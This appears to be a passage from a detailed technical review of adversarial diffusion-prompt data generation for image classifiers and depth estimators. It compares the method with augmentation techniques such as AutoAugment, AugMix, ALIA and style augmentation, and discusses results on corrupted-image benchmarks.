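One drawback of the new objective is that it treats every confident answer alike. If a camouflaged giraffe makes the classifier 94% sure of "cattle", the mistake is real and useful, but it also scores 3.96. The search therefore misses some of the worst real failures in order to avoid false ones. Yeo and colleagues also point out that the objective does not discourage adding an animal from outside the seven classes. A lion next to a giraffe might confuse the classifier while leaving "giraffe" the only correct answer on the list, but a lion in an empty scene would make the label "background" wrong.

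### Why a confidence filter removes the wrong pictures

It may be easier to let the generator make mistakes and remove the bad images afterwards, as ALIA does with its confidence filter. This can work reasonably well when the prompts are fixed in advance, because a low probability for the label may then mean that the generator failed to draw what the label describes.

An adversarial search optimises the prompt to produce pictures for which the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. If the classifier gives the camouflaged giraffe a probability of 0.05 for "giraffe", the filter discards the picture, even though its label is right and the classifier needs such pictures for training. A picture with a second animal in the distance may get 0.9 and be kept. The remaining pictures are mostly ones the classifier already handles well, so the filter removes most of the difficult pictures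 that the search was meant to find.

Leaving the filter out of the comparison probably lowered ALIA's accuracy only slightly, since the ALIA paper reported drops of 2 points on iWildCam and 1.4 on Waterbirds without it.

A useful filter would need evidence about the label that the search has not optimised against. Human inspection or a model with different weaknesses could provide it, such as the classifier trained on outline drawings that Liu and colleagues added to SAGE. RiskyDiff, another method for generating pictures that a model gets wrong, uses a separate conformity score for this. Yeo and colleagues instead rely on their restrictions during generation.

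### Why semantic segmentation was out of reach

In semantic segmentation, the label gives the class of every pixel, such as "chair" or "floor". Inpainting doesn't help, for the same reason as with depth. ControlNet has a version that takes a segmentation map, but Yeo and colleagues found that its images did not follow the map accurately enough to be useful for training.

The paper doesn't analyse why the segmentation version did worse than the depth version, but segmentation labels are easier to make wrong in at least one way. If the generator turns a cupboard into a bookcase of the same shape, the depth map is still nearly right, while the segmentation label is wrong for every pixel of the object. An adversarial search would make this worse by favouring prompts that cause such swaps.

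Better conditioning, which researchers are still working on, would therefore extend the method to more tasks. Sangare, Maglo and colleagues note in *Improving Controllable Generation* that earlier methods train the added network with the same loss as the original generator, which can make training very slow. They propose supervising the added network on the clean image instead.

Even with perfect conditioning, the method could only reuse labels from the original training set. It can turn a Taskonomy living room into a foggy or painted one, but the walls and furniture stay where they were. A U-Net that will be used outdoors also needs depth maps of streets and fields, which prompts can't supply. Yeo and colleagues suggest training a second generative model to produce new labels, which the image generator could then turn into pictures.

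## How does this differ from ordinary data augmentation?

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images one already has. Suppose the training set contains a photograph of a living room and its depth map. An engineer can mirror the photograph, crop it or make its colours warmer. The engineer must mirror or crop the depth map in the same way, but doesn't need to change it when the colours change. These operations take so little computation that a program can apply them afresh each time the photograph comes up in training.

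Each operation assumes that some property of the picture doesn't affect the label, and whether this is true depends on the task. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018) point out in *AutoAugment* that mirroring helps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Mirroring a 3 produces a shape that is no longer a digit. For depth, even cropping can make the label wrong. If the program enlarges the crop to the original size, the sofa looks closer, but the depth map still puts it at 2 metres.

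Some methods combine two photographs. Mixup averages them pixel by pixel and averages their labels in the same proportion, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into the other and weights the two labels by area, so the label is wrong if the rectangle from the dog photograph contains only grass. Mixup makes little sense for depth. If a pixel shows a sofa at 2 metres in one photograph and a wall at 4 metres in the other, an equal blend labels it 3 metres, though neither room has a surface there. CutMix gives every pixel a true depth, as long as it pastes the matching rectangle into the depth map too.

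RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations from a list, with one strength setting for all of them. Chaining many operations gives more variety, but the picture soon stops looking like a photograph. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) designed *AugMix* to avoid this. It runs three short chains of one to three random operations each and blends the results with the original:

new image = m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁·A₁(x) + w₂·A₂(x) + w₃·A₃(x)).

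Here x is the original photograph and A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the chains, such as a rotation followed by a reduction in the number of colour shades. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are random and add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1, so on average half of the result is the original photograph. AugMix also adds a term to the training loss that penalises the classifier for giving different predictions for the original and two blended versions of it.

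AugMix leaves out operations that resemble the test corruptions, such as changes in contrast and brightness. Even so, it cut the average error of four networks on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10 to 12.5%, from 29.0% with only flips and crops. The error was 23.5% with Mixup and 30.3% with CutMix. For the living room, only AugMix's colour operations would be safe, because blending a rotated copy with the original gives the sofa two outlines, and the depth map fits only one of them.

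### Letting results choose the operations

AutoAugment replaces the engineer's choice of operations with a search. It chooses from 16 operations, each with 10 possible strengths and 11 probabilities of being applied. A policy consists of five pairs of operations, and the program picks one pair at random for each training image. This allows about 2.9 × 10³² policies. A small neural network generates a policy, a second network trains with it, and the first network receives the second's accuracy on held-out validation images as a score. The search tries about 15,000 policies per dataset and combines the best five into a single policy.

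AutoAugment looks for changes that make the trained network more accurate on ordinary images, although Yeo and colleagues list it among the methods that generate data to maximise a network's loss. It therefore drops operations that ruin labels, because they lower validation accuracy, whereas a search for high loss would favour them. For example, inverting the colours is common in the policies for photographs of house numbers, where a white 7 on black means the same as a black 7 on white, but almost never appears in good policies for CIFAR-10.

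AutoAugment has to train a network for every score it uses as feedback. Cubuk and colleagues report that the search took 5,000 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet. *Population Based Augmentation* (2019) estimates that the CIFAR-10 search costs about $7,500 and describes a method that reaches similar accuracy for about $7.50. An adversarial search over prompts avoids this expense because it never has to train the task model.

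### Searching among tiny changes to pixels

Pixel-level adversarial training also uses the task model's errors, but it limits how far each pixel may change, commonly to 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. At each step, it makes every pixel slightly brighter or darker, whichever raises the model's loss, and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. After several steps, the model trains on the altered images. The process starts again for the next batch because training changes which alterations raise the loss.

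The living room still looks the same to a person, but the model may now place the wall at the wrong distance. The limit helps keep the label correct, because a change of 8 brightness levels cannot move a sofa. It also excludes most of the changes that occur in real camera images. Fog might raise the brightness of the sofa's dark side from 60 to 140, a change ten times the limit.

This may explain why the method reduced the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images only from 29.0% to 27.2% in the AugMix comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues add that it tends to increase training time about tenfold and substantially lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Much of the extra time is spent repeating the search for every batch, whereas an adversarial prompt can be reused.

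### ALIA, an open loop with a diffusion model

A diffusion model can make much larger changes than any of these methods. *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (Dunlap, Umino et al., 2023) introduces ALIA, which uses a diffusion model without a search. A model called BLIP captions every training image. The captions may get a bird's species wrong, but ALIA needs only their descriptions of the surroundings. GPT-4 condenses 200 of the captions into a handful of settings, and a second prompt instructs it to remove any mention of the class and keep fewer than ten descriptions. An image editor based on Stable Diffusion then applies the descriptions to the training images, usually with SDEdit. For a set of living rooms, one description might be "a room at night with a lamp on".

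ALIA usually captions the training set, so it can only describe surroundings that already occur there, though it can combine them in new ways, such as a landbird on a beach. Yeo and colleagues describe the captions as coming from images of the test conditions, which is true of the iWildCam experiment, where Dunlap and colleagues captioned empty photographs from the test locations. Good descriptions matter most when the test surroundings differ from the training ones. Replacing ALIA's descriptions with a hand-written prompt lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on Waterbirds, but by only 0.2 on CUB, a set of 200 bird species whose test photographs resemble the training ones. On CUB, standard augmentation beat ALIA after Dunlap and colleagues corrected a bug in their code.

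Two filters then check the pictures. One uses CLIP to remove pictures that no longer show a bird or an animal. The other uses a classifier trained on the original images. Its threshold for each class is the average probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label on the training images. It removes a picture if the probability of the predicted class reaches that class's threshold, whether the prediction is right or wrong.

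Suppose the thresholds for "giraffe" and "cattle" are both 0.9. The filter discards an edited giraffe that scores 0.95 for "giraffe", because the edit probably changed too little. It also discards one that scores 0.95 for "cattle", because the edit may have damaged the animal. It keeps a picture that scores 0.6 for either class. The filter thus keeps pictures whose classification is uncertain, which is close to what Yeo and colleagues search for on iWildCam.

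### The four approaches side by side

| | Hand-made changes | Pixel-level adversarial training | ALIA | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what chooses the change | an engineer lists the operations, chance picks among them | a gradient search for each photograph | GPT-4, from captions | a gradient search for a prompt shared by many pictures |
| What can change | colours, position, framing | every pixel, by a few brightness levels | anything the editor can draw from a short description | anything the generator can draw from a prompt embedding |
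| Feedback | none, or validation accuracy in AutoAugment | the task model's loss | none for the prompts, only a filter at the end | the task model's loss |
| What protects the label | the choice of operations | the limit on each pixel | mild edits and two filters | ControlNet or inpainting, early stopping, SDEdit |
| Cost | almost nothing, or 1,000 to 15,000 GPU-hours for an AutoAugment search | about ten times the training time | 7 hours for two edits of each of 6,052 iWildCam photographs | 16 GPU-hours for 32 depth prompts, plus making the pictures |
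| The living room afterwards | mirrored, in warmer colours | looks the same | perhaps the same room at night | the same layout in an unfamiliar style |

AutoAugment and pixel-level adversarial training both use feedback, so feedback alone doesn't distinguish adversarial prompts. AutoAugment's 10³² policies all combine the same 16 operations, and none can add patterned wallpaper behind a sofa or light the sofa from below. ALIA's editor can make both changes, but only if the description includes them. An adversarial prompt combines the generator's range with feedback from the task model. Besnier and colleagues' GAN search used the same kind of feedback but had a narrower range.

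The wider range also makes it harder to keep labels correct, because nobody can list every change that a prompt embedding might make to a room. By contrast, an engineer can check 16 operations one by one, and can work out in advance the largest change that a pixel limit allows.

### Are harder images better training images?

Yeo and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts are useful for improving the model because they produce pictures with a high loss. They support this by citing a 2021 paper by Deng and colleagues on adversarial training and transfer learning, which is a rather different setting.

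Hard pictures can be expected to teach a classifier more than easy ones, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the labelled class's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives that class. By this measure, 95 easy pictures at p = 0.99 contribute about as much as one hard picture at p = 0.05. Generators that aren't steered towards hard pictures can produce many easy ones. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, found that plausible generated pictures of injuries were often easier to classify than real ones.

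The argument is weaker for the U-Net because the gradient of an absolute error has the same size whether the predicted depth is wrong by a centimetre or a metre. An image with a high loss therefore doesn't produce a larger gradient at each pixel. Its advantage has to come from errors that go in the same direction, as when a style makes every wall look too far away. On familiar rooms, the remaining errors go in both directions, so their gradients partly cancel.

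However, a picture can be hard for a model without resembling anything the model will be used on. A depth estimator would probably do badly on living rooms turned upside down, and the labels would stay correct if the depth maps were turned over too. But training on these pictures wouldn't help if the camera is always upright. Something like this happened on Waterbirds. When few generated pictures were added to the training set, the adversarial prompts of Yeo and colleagues did about as well as the fixed prompt "nature", and when more were added, they did worse. The pictures fooled the classifier, but their backgrounds looked nothing like the land and water in the test set.

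That explains why the pictures helped little, but perhaps not why adding more of them made the comparison worse. One possible reason is that each class had its own four prompts. The style of a generated background then predicts the type of bird, and the classifier can learn this new shortcut instead of the bird. When the search is steered towards land and water, the shortcut is harmless or even helpful, because it links landbirds with water, which counteracts the false link in the original photographs.

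The pictures with the highest loss are the most useful for training when their labels are right, but also the most harmful when their labels are wrong. If the generator produces an elephant and the label is "giraffe", the model may give "giraffe" a probability of 0.01, and training on the picture then pushes the model in the wrong direction with a strength of 0.99. It can therefore be worth discarding many pictures to get clean labels. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which paediatric dermatologists approved or rejected generated images one by one. Training with only the approved images gave better results than training with all of them.

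Pictures can also be hard because they look unreal. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) warns that indiscriminate use of generated images can make a model generalise worse because of their visual flaws. The number of pictures added matters too. On CUB, which has 4,994 training photographs, ALIA's edited pictures raised accuracy until about 1,000 had been added, and then accuracy began to decline. Pictures generated from text alone lowered it almost at once. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the classifier overfits to the look of the generated pictures. Making the pictures look better does not reliably help, since *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) found that newer text-to-image models produce worse training data than older ones.

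Some unrealistic images make good training data. Style augmentation repaints photographs in the style of other images, and DeepAugment distorts them by altering the internals of an image-to-image network. Both did about as well as adversarial prompts in the depth experiments. Zhang and colleagues also note that models trained entirely on computer-rendered scenes can work on real photographs if the textures, lighting and backgrounds vary enough. For depth estimation, a purple sofa is probably harmless, because colour is not a reliable cue to distance. False shadows or distorted perspective are more harmful, because a depth estimator relies on shadows and perspective to judge distance.

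The loss alone doesn't distinguish a useful purple sofa from a harmful bent wall. Feedback like AutoAugment's could help distinguish them, at least in part. One could fine-tune a copy of the task model on the pictures from each prompt and keep the prompts that lower the loss on real validation photographs. For the U-Net, this would take 32 short training runs instead of AutoAugment's 15,000. The validation photographs would have to include some unusual conditions, or the test would mostly favour prompts that produce ordinary rooms.

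## Does training on the images improve robustness to unseen corruptions?

Training on the images moderately improves robustness to unseen corruptions in depth estimation. When Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned the U-Net on images generated from adversarial prompts, its error on Common Corruptions fell by 12%, or by 15% if they also used SDEdit. The search used no information about the corruptions. However, style augmentation, which needs neither a diffusion model nor a search, did about as well on the U-Net and much better on DPT.

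### The test images

Common Corruptions (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) has 15 standard corruption types, each a simple image operation with five severities. They cover noise, blur, weather such as fog and snow, and digital damage such as heavy JPEG compression. The operations don't account for distance, so the fog is about as thick in front of a nearby sofa as in front of the far wall.

Kar, Yeo and Zamir followed in 2022 with 3D Common Corruptions, which uses a depth map to make the damage more realistic. The standard formula for fog of this kind is

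foggy colour = s·(surface colour) + (1 − s)·(fog colour), with s = e^(−βd),

where d is the distance to the surface and β is the thickness of the fog. If β is 0.35 per metre, about half of the light from a sofa 2 metres away reaches the camera, but only a quarter of the light from a wall 4 metres away. Other types in the suite blur the parts of the room that are out of focus, or imitate a camera that moves during the exposure.

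Blur and fog don't move the walls, so a damaged photograph keeps the depth map of the clean one. The U-Net's error on a suite is the average of

|f(T(x)) − y|

over all photographs x, corruption types and severities, where T is the operation that damages the photograph, f is the U-Net and y is the true depth.

Yeo and colleagues also tested the U-Net on Replica, a dataset of digital replicas of indoor spaces. Its images are clean but show different rooms and were made by a different process, so the test measures how the U-Net handles a change of dataset and gives little evidence about corruptions.

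### What a fair test requires

A corruption counts as unseen only if it is not used in data generation, training or model selection. The prompt search meets this condition for data generation because it used only depth maps from the training data and the task model's loss. The generator's training data almost certainly included fog and blur, so these corruptions are new only to the task model. That exposure is acceptable because the method is meant to transfer some of what the generator has learned to the task model.

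In their 2024 preprint, Yeo and colleagues don't explain how they chose the settings for depth, such as the SDEdit strength of 0.6, or how they decided when to stop fine-tuning. If they looked at errors on corrupted test images when making these choices, the published errors are probably a little too low.

Whether a corruption is unseen also depends on the task model's earlier training. Yeo and colleagues ran their search on a second version of DPT, which had already trained on corruptions from both suites. They published images from that search but reported robustness only for the version trained on Omnidata alone. Testing the second version on those suites would not have measured robustness to unseen corruptions.

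To rule out simpler explanations, Yeo and colleagues also compare adversarial prompts with three alternatives: extra training on the original photographs, the agnostic prompt "room", and unoptimised random vectors. The preprint's appendix adds two kinds of augmentation that need less compute.

### Results for the U-Net

The errors below come from the preprint and are average absolute errors times 100.

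| Extra training data | Clean | Common Corruptions | 3D Common Corruptions | Replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original photographs only) | 2.35 | 4.93 | 4.79 | 5.38 |
| Agnostic prompt "room" | 2.47 | 5.03 | 4.17 | 5.30 |
| Random vectors | 2.38 | 4.96 | 4.11 | 5.14 |
| Adversarial prompts | 2.49 | 4.36 | 4.02 | 5.12 |
| Adversarial prompts with SDEdit | 2.59 | 4.20 | 3.88 | 4.96 |
| Style augmentation | 2.42 | 4.15 | 3.85 | 5.16 |
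| DeepAugment | 2.42 | 4.24 | 3.70 | 5.01 |

With SDEdit, fine-tuning on images from adversarial prompts reduced the error by 15% on Common Corruptions, 19% on 3D Common Corruptions and 8% on Replica. Common Corruptions raises the U-Net's error from 2.35 to 4.93, and the fine-tuning removes 0.73 of that 2.58 increase, or 28%. The U-Net still does far worse on corrupted photographs than on clean ones.

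On Common Corruptions, neither the random vectors (4.96) nor "room" improved on training with no extra data (4.93), while adversarial prompts without SDEdit reached 4.36. The gain on this suite therefore depends almost entirely on feedback from the U-Net.

On 3D Common Corruptions, feedback mattered much less. The plain prompt "room" reduced the error from 4.79 to 4.17, about two thirds of the best gain from adversarial prompts. Random vectors reduced it to 4.11, and the search reduced it only to 4.02. On Replica, random vectors and adversarial prompts had nearly equal errors of 5.14 and 5.12.

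Yeo and colleagues don't explain this difference between the suites. One possibility is that 3D Common Corruptions includes lighting changes, such as a camera flash, and ordinary generated rooms already vary enough in lighting to help with them. Adversarial prompts produce busier, more varied surfaces, which may train the U-Net to rely less on fine texture. That would help against noise and compression, which spoil texture but leave the layout of the room visible. Checking this would require the error for each type of corruption.

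SDEdit lowered the error by a further 0.14 to 0.16 on all three shifted test sets. But no run combined SDEdit with the prompt "room" or with random vectors. Starting from a real photograph might improve the pictures from any prompt, in which case this part of the gain wouldn't be due to the adversarial prompts.

### The cost on clean photographs

Training on images from adversarial prompts raised the U-Net's error on clean photographs by 6% without SDEdit and by 10% with it (from 2.35 to 2.59). Training on images from random vectors raised the error by only about 1%.

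Label mismatch may explain the higher clean error, since a U-Net that trains on slightly wrong depth maps should become slightly less accurate everywhere. But the clean error was highest with SDEdit, which is supposed to reduce mismatch and produces pictures that look more like the original photographs. The difference between 2.49 and 2.59 may just be chance, because Yeo and colleagues report only one figure for each kind of data.

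Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the U-Net will meet damaged photographs. Suppose that a share q of its photographs are about as bad as the average image in Common Corruptions and that the rest are clean. With SDEdit, fine-tuning changes the average error (times 100) by

0.24·(1 − q) − 0.73·q.

This is negative, meaning an improvement, only if q is more than 0.24/0.97, or about 25%. The threshold is about 20% without SDEdit and about 8% with style augmentation. For a camera in a well-lit home, training on adversarial pictures would probably raise the average error. It could still be worthwhile for a robot if a large error in smoke is much more dangerous than many small errors in good light.

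### Results for DPT

DPT had already been trained on more varied pictures than the U-Net. The test uses DPT's training loss, the Midas loss, which doesn't depend on the overall scale and offset of the predicted depths, so it doesn't change if fog makes every surface look 20% too far away. The loss values, multiplied by 10 here, can be compared with each other but not with the U-Net's.

| Extra training data | Common Corruptions | 3D Common Corruptions |
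|---|---|---|
| None (original images only) | 3.76 | 3.42 |
| Agnostic prompt "room" | 4.06 | 3.58 |
| Random vectors | 3.88 | 3.51 |
| Adversarial prompts | 3.40 | 3.28 |
| Adversarial prompts with SDEdit | 3.35 | 3.25 |
| Style augmentation | 2.80 | 3.10 |
| DeepAugment | 2.83 | 3.70 (possibly a misprint) |

Adversarial prompts with SDEdit lowered the loss by 11% on Common Corruptions and 5% on 3D Common Corruptions. These reductions are smaller than the U-Net's, especially on 3D Common Corruptions, where the U-Net's error fell by 19%.

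Training on images generated from "room" raised DPT's loss by 8% on Common Corruptions and by 5% on 3D Common Corruptions, where the same images had helped the U-Net a lot. Images from random vectors also raised the loss, but by less. This is likely because DPT's five datasets already contained most of the variety that plain generated rooms can offer, so it gained little from them and still had to learn from their artefacts and imperfect labels. The case for feedback is stronger with DPT than with the U-Net, because generated images helped DPT only when they came from a search.

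The preprint reports neither a clean test error nor a Replica error for the fine-tuned DPT models, so it is unclear whether their gain in robustness came with worse predictions on clean photographs, as the U-Net's did.

### Two older methods that need no diffusion model

Style augmentation goes back to work by Geirhos and colleagues in 2018 on classifiers that relied too much on texture. A common fast way to repaint a photograph in the style of a painting passes both images through a neural network and adjusts the photograph's features, the numbers that the network computes at each position, according to

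new feature = σ_p·(feature − μ)/σ + μ_p.

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of one kind of feature across the photograph, and μ_p and σ_p are the same quantities for the painting. A decoder then turns the new features into a picture. The formula changes each feature's average level and spread but keeps its pattern across the image. The sofa therefore stays where it was, but its surface now looks like brushstrokes, and the original depth map still fits at least roughly.

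DeepAugment, from a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, distorts photographs inside an image-to-image network such as an autoencoder. Neither method uses the task model's errors.

Yeo and colleagues describe the results of style augmentation and DeepAugment as comparable to those of adversarial prompts, which is fair for the U-Net. Style augmentation had slightly lower error than the SDEdit version of adversarial prompts on Common Corruptions (4.15 against 4.20) and 3D Common Corruptions (3.85 against 3.88), but higher error on Replica (5.16 against 4.96). DeepAugment was slightly worse than the SDEdit version on Common Corruptions and Replica, but clearly better on 3D Common Corruptions (3.70 against 3.88). Both methods raised the error on clean photographs by 3%, compared with 10% for adversarial prompts with SDEdit.

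For DPT, style augmentation helped more than adversarial prompts, so "comparable" is too generous to the prompts. Style augmentation cut the loss on Common Corruptions by 26%, from 3.76 to 2.80, while adversarial prompts cut it by 11%. Its loss was also lower on 3D Common Corruptions, at 3.10 against 3.25. DeepAugment did nearly as well as style augmentation on Common Corruptions, but its figure of 3.70 on 3D Common Corruptions would make it worse than no extra data, which is odd after such a large gain on the other suite. The same number appears for the U-Net, whose loss is on a different scale, so it may be a copying error.

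Style augmentation beat adversarial prompts on both suites with both models. Replica is the only shifted test set on which adversarial prompts beat both older methods, and their lead over DeepAugment there was just 1%.

These results limit what the comparison with random vectors can show. Feedback from the task model improves this generator's images, but random styles from an older technique protect against Common Corruptions at least as well, so feedback isn't necessary for that kind of robustness. Perhaps both methods work by making texture an unreliable guide to depth. If so, an adversarial search is an indirect way to find textures that differ enough from those in the training photographs.

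Three gaps in the evidence could change these conclusions. The preprint doesn't give the number of repainted or distorted photographs used for the two older methods, so the amounts of data may not be equal. Yeo and colleagues also didn't combine the methods, although adversarial pictures might add something to style augmentation even if they do worse alone. Their depth comparison leaves out plain changes of colour and contrast, which take even less compute.

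### How reliable the figures are

The depth results have no error bars. Yeo and colleagues trained with three random seeds for classification and reported the spread, but they give only one number per method for depth. A gap such as 4.15 against 4.20 could easily be due to chance. Ideally, a repeat would include new prompt searches as well as new fine-tuning runs, since a different set of 32 prompts might produce better or worse pictures.

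The gain on Common Corruptions is probably real. The difference between random vectors and adversarial prompts was large for both models (0.60 for the U-Net and 0.48 for DPT, on their separate scales). The eight-round experiment adds some support because its result was similar with different prompts. The U-Net's corresponding difference of 0.09 on 3D Common Corruptions is much less convincing. Adversarial prompts beat both "room" and random vectors in all five comparisons on shifted images, but three of these used the same fine-tuned U-Net, so the five results are not all independent.

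The averages also do not show which corruptions improved. If all 15 types count equally, a fall of 0.73 could mean that every type improved by 0.73, or that five types improved by 2.19 each and the other ten did not change. Some could even have become worse. The only plots for single corruptions cover blur and fog, and they come from the guided experiments, where the search does use information about the corruption.

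A plain average also gives the most weight to the corruptions that cause the largest errors. On ImageNet-C, which applies Common Corruptions to ImageNet photographs, researchers usually correct for this by dividing a classifier's error on each corruption by the error of an old reference network, AlexNet, before averaging. Yeo and colleagues mention no such correction for depth, so a few severe corruptions may account for much of their result.

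The 2025 journal version doesn't seem to have changed the main figures. Yeo and colleagues' project page for that version leaves out style augmentation and DeepAugment, so a reader who sees only that page would think adversarial prompts were the best method tested. The journal version's abstract lists corruptions among the shifts tested, whereas the preprint's abstract named only spurious correlations and unseen domains. This change makes the depth results more prominent in the argument.

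As of October 2026, there appears to be no independent replication. One would be useful, particularly because Yeo and Zamir helped create both the method and one of the two test suites.

### Classifiers and ImageNet-C

There also appears to be no published test of adversarial prompts on ImageNet-C, the usual benchmark for classifiers on corrupted images. In their classification experiments, Yeo and colleagues tested new backgrounds and camera locations instead.

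The depth results may not carry over to inpainting, which keeps the animal's original pixels, so the classifier never trains on an animal that the generator has blurred or covered in fog. ImageNet-C damages the whole photograph, including the object the classifier must recognise. Training on new backgrounds might still help by making the classifier attend to the animal, but wouldn't teach the classifier what a blurred animal looks like.

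Scale is another obstacle. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so using four prompts per class, as on Waterbirds, would take 4,000 searches. That is 2,000 GPU-hours if each search takes half an hour, as in the depth experiments. Sharing prompts between classes, as on iWildCam, would take much less compute.

*ImageNet-sES* (2026) gives indirect evidence that generated images can improve robustness to corruptions. It imitates changes in lighting and camera settings with CycleGAN, a GAN that translates pictures from one look to another, and checks the results against photographs retaken with a real camera under different conditions. Training on the translated pictures improved accuracy under such changes and added to the gains from standard augmentation. It also helped on ImageNet-C, so pictures that imitate one family of degradations can help with others. However, the method starts from known physical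 conditions and doesn't search for a classifier's failures, so it supports the use of generated images in general more than it supports adversarial prompts.

The two approaches to variety can also work together. Applying style transfer to synthetic images worsens their score on the usual measure of image quality, but it can make them more useful for training against corruptions. This is consistent with the strong results of style augmentation on depth.

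A closely related problem is single domain generalization, which means training a classifier on one kind of image, such as photographs, so that it also works on kinds it has never seen, such as sketches. In *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) present PAPT, which learns prompt vectors for new styles. Despite the word "adversarial" in the title, PAPT does not use the classifier's loss to find these vectors. It keeps a memory bank of styles, starting with a few that a person has described in words. It then learns a vector whose pictures resemble none of the stored styles but still show the right class, adds it to the bank and repeats. Xu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on standard datasets, which suggests that varied styles can help a good deal even without feedback from the classifier.

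Their successor method, *PAPT++* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), adds feedback from the classifier and is the closest later work to adversarial prompts. Xu and colleagues argue that pictures should be difficult for the current classifier as well as varied. They raise the classifier's loss by adjusting a small set of extra weights inside the generator, while the prompt stays fixed at wording such as "a photo of a dog". A set of reference pictures for each class helps keep the generator's output within that class. The method alternates between making difficult pictures and training the classifier on them. Xu and colleagues report strong generalization to corruptions and state-of-the-art results on the standard benchmarks. These results are encouraging for the idea of training on failures, but the method differs from a prompt search in too many ways to count as a replication.

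PAPT++ also comes with a theoretical account of when this kind of training should work. It treats the problem as

minimum over classifiers of the maximum over Q in U of the average loss on Q,

where each Q is a possible collection of images and U is the set of collections that the generator may produce. If the maximum is low, the classifier does well on everything in U. Its error on an unseen condition is then limited too, apart from three allowances. The search may have missed the worst collection, the training sample is finite, and the unseen condition may lie partly outside U.

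Whether the images improve robustness to an unseen corruption probably depends most on whether the generator can produce that corruption. Fog and odd lighting are common in photographs, so a text-to-image generator can draw them, and an adversarial search might find prompts that produce them. Sensor noise is harder to generate because generators learn to produce clean pictures. Yeo and colleagues had trouble getting their generator to produce noise even in guided experiments. If the unguided prompts did reduce the U-Net's error on noisy photographs, they probably did so indirectly, by making it less dependent on texture.

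## What changes when the search is steered towards a known condition?

An unguided search can end at any style that the task model handles badly, whether or not that style will occur in use. Engineers often know some of the conditions the model will face. They may expect a robot to work in fog, or a wildlife classifier to receive photographs from two new cameras. Yeo and colleagues therefore add a term to the search that pulls the pictures towards such a condition, the *target*, and call the result a *guided adversarial prompt*. A *guided prompt* matches the target without using the task model's errors. Yeo and colleagues call the guidance optional in the abstract of the 2025 journal version. The figures below come from their 2024 preprint.

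In the experiments, steering usually made a small number of added pictures more useful. But a model that trains on pictures of a condition its engineer already knows is adapting to that condition, so the results provide little evidence about how it would perform in unseen conditions.

### The guidance loss

The engineer supplies short descriptions of the target, unlabelled photographs from it, or both. CLIP turns each description or photograph into a vector, and the method averages these vectors. The search then chooses w to minimise

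E_y E_x [ −L(f(x), y) + λ_t·‖T(w) − e_t‖² − λ_i·cos(I(x), e_i) ].

The first term is the adversarial loss from before. T(w) is CLIP's encoding of the prompt, e_t is the average encoding of the descriptions, and ‖T(w) − e_t‖² is the squared distance between them. I(x) is CLIP's encoding of the generated picture, and e_i is the average encoding of the photographs. The cosine is 1 if these two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The weights λ_t and λ_i set how much each kind of guidance counts, and a weight of zero turns that kind off.

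The text term compares the prompt with the descriptions and doesn't use the generated pictures, so it cannot correct the generator if "fog" produces only a faint haze. Without the adversarial term, the text guidance of Yeo and colleagues is therefore open-loop, like ALIA. The image term does use the generated pictures.

Averaging also has side effects. The average of two equal-length vectors at right angles is about 30% shorter than either, so on Waterbirds the team stretched the averaged text vector back to the mean length of the originals. An average can also be unlike any of its members. The average of daytime and night-time photographs might be closest to a picture taken at dusk, which is a good reason to give day and night separate prompts, as the team did on iWildCam.

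| | Depth | Waterbirds | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target information | the corruption's name, or 100 photographs with the corruption | ALIA's seven descriptions | 64 photographs from each of four groups |
| Text weight λ_t | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Image weight λ_i | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The weights mean different things in each column because the task models' losses have different scales. On iWildCam, a rise of 0.1 in the cosine counts as much as an improvement of 1 in the adversarial loss. For the U-Net, a rise of 0.01 in the cosine counts as much as an improvement of 0.05 in the loss, which is most of the gap between its loss on clean photographs (about 0.025) and the early-stopping threshold of 0.08. If the terms are added unscaled, as the formula shows, the U-Net's errors mainly affect the choice between pictures that CLIP rates about equally.

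The iWildCam search runs for 10,000 steps and leaves out the adversarial loss for the first 2,000, so that the prompt can reach the target before the search looks for failures there.

### Fog, blur and noise

The U-Net improved fastest on defocus blur, the softness of a photograph taken out of focus. With 100 blurred photographs as the target, adding as few as 10 generated pictures to the U-Net's training data lowered its error on blurred images far more than adding pictures from unguided adversarial prompts or the prompt "room" did.

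Guided prompts also produced the fast gain, without any feedback from the U-Net, so the gain comes from the guidance. The adversarial term mattered later, once enough pictures had been added. Guided adversarial prompts then gave lower errors than guided prompts on fog and blur, in both Common Corruptions and 3D Common Corruptions.

The pictures suggest why. Guided prompts produced mild fog and blur, whether the target was a word or a set of photographs, while guided adversarial prompts made both much more severe. CLIP probably recognises that a room is foggy more reliably than it measures how thick the fog is, so a light haze satisfies the guidance. The U-Net's error keeps growing as the fog thickens, so the adversarial term favours thicker fog. This matters for the test because the suites apply each corruption at several severities, and pictures with a light haze resemble only the mildest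 ones.

*Difficulty Controlled Diffusion Model for Synthesizing Effective Training Data* (2024) reports a similar pattern in image classification. On its own, matching the generator to the target domain produced mostly easy images and limited gains. The paper's proposed method controls image difficulty separately.

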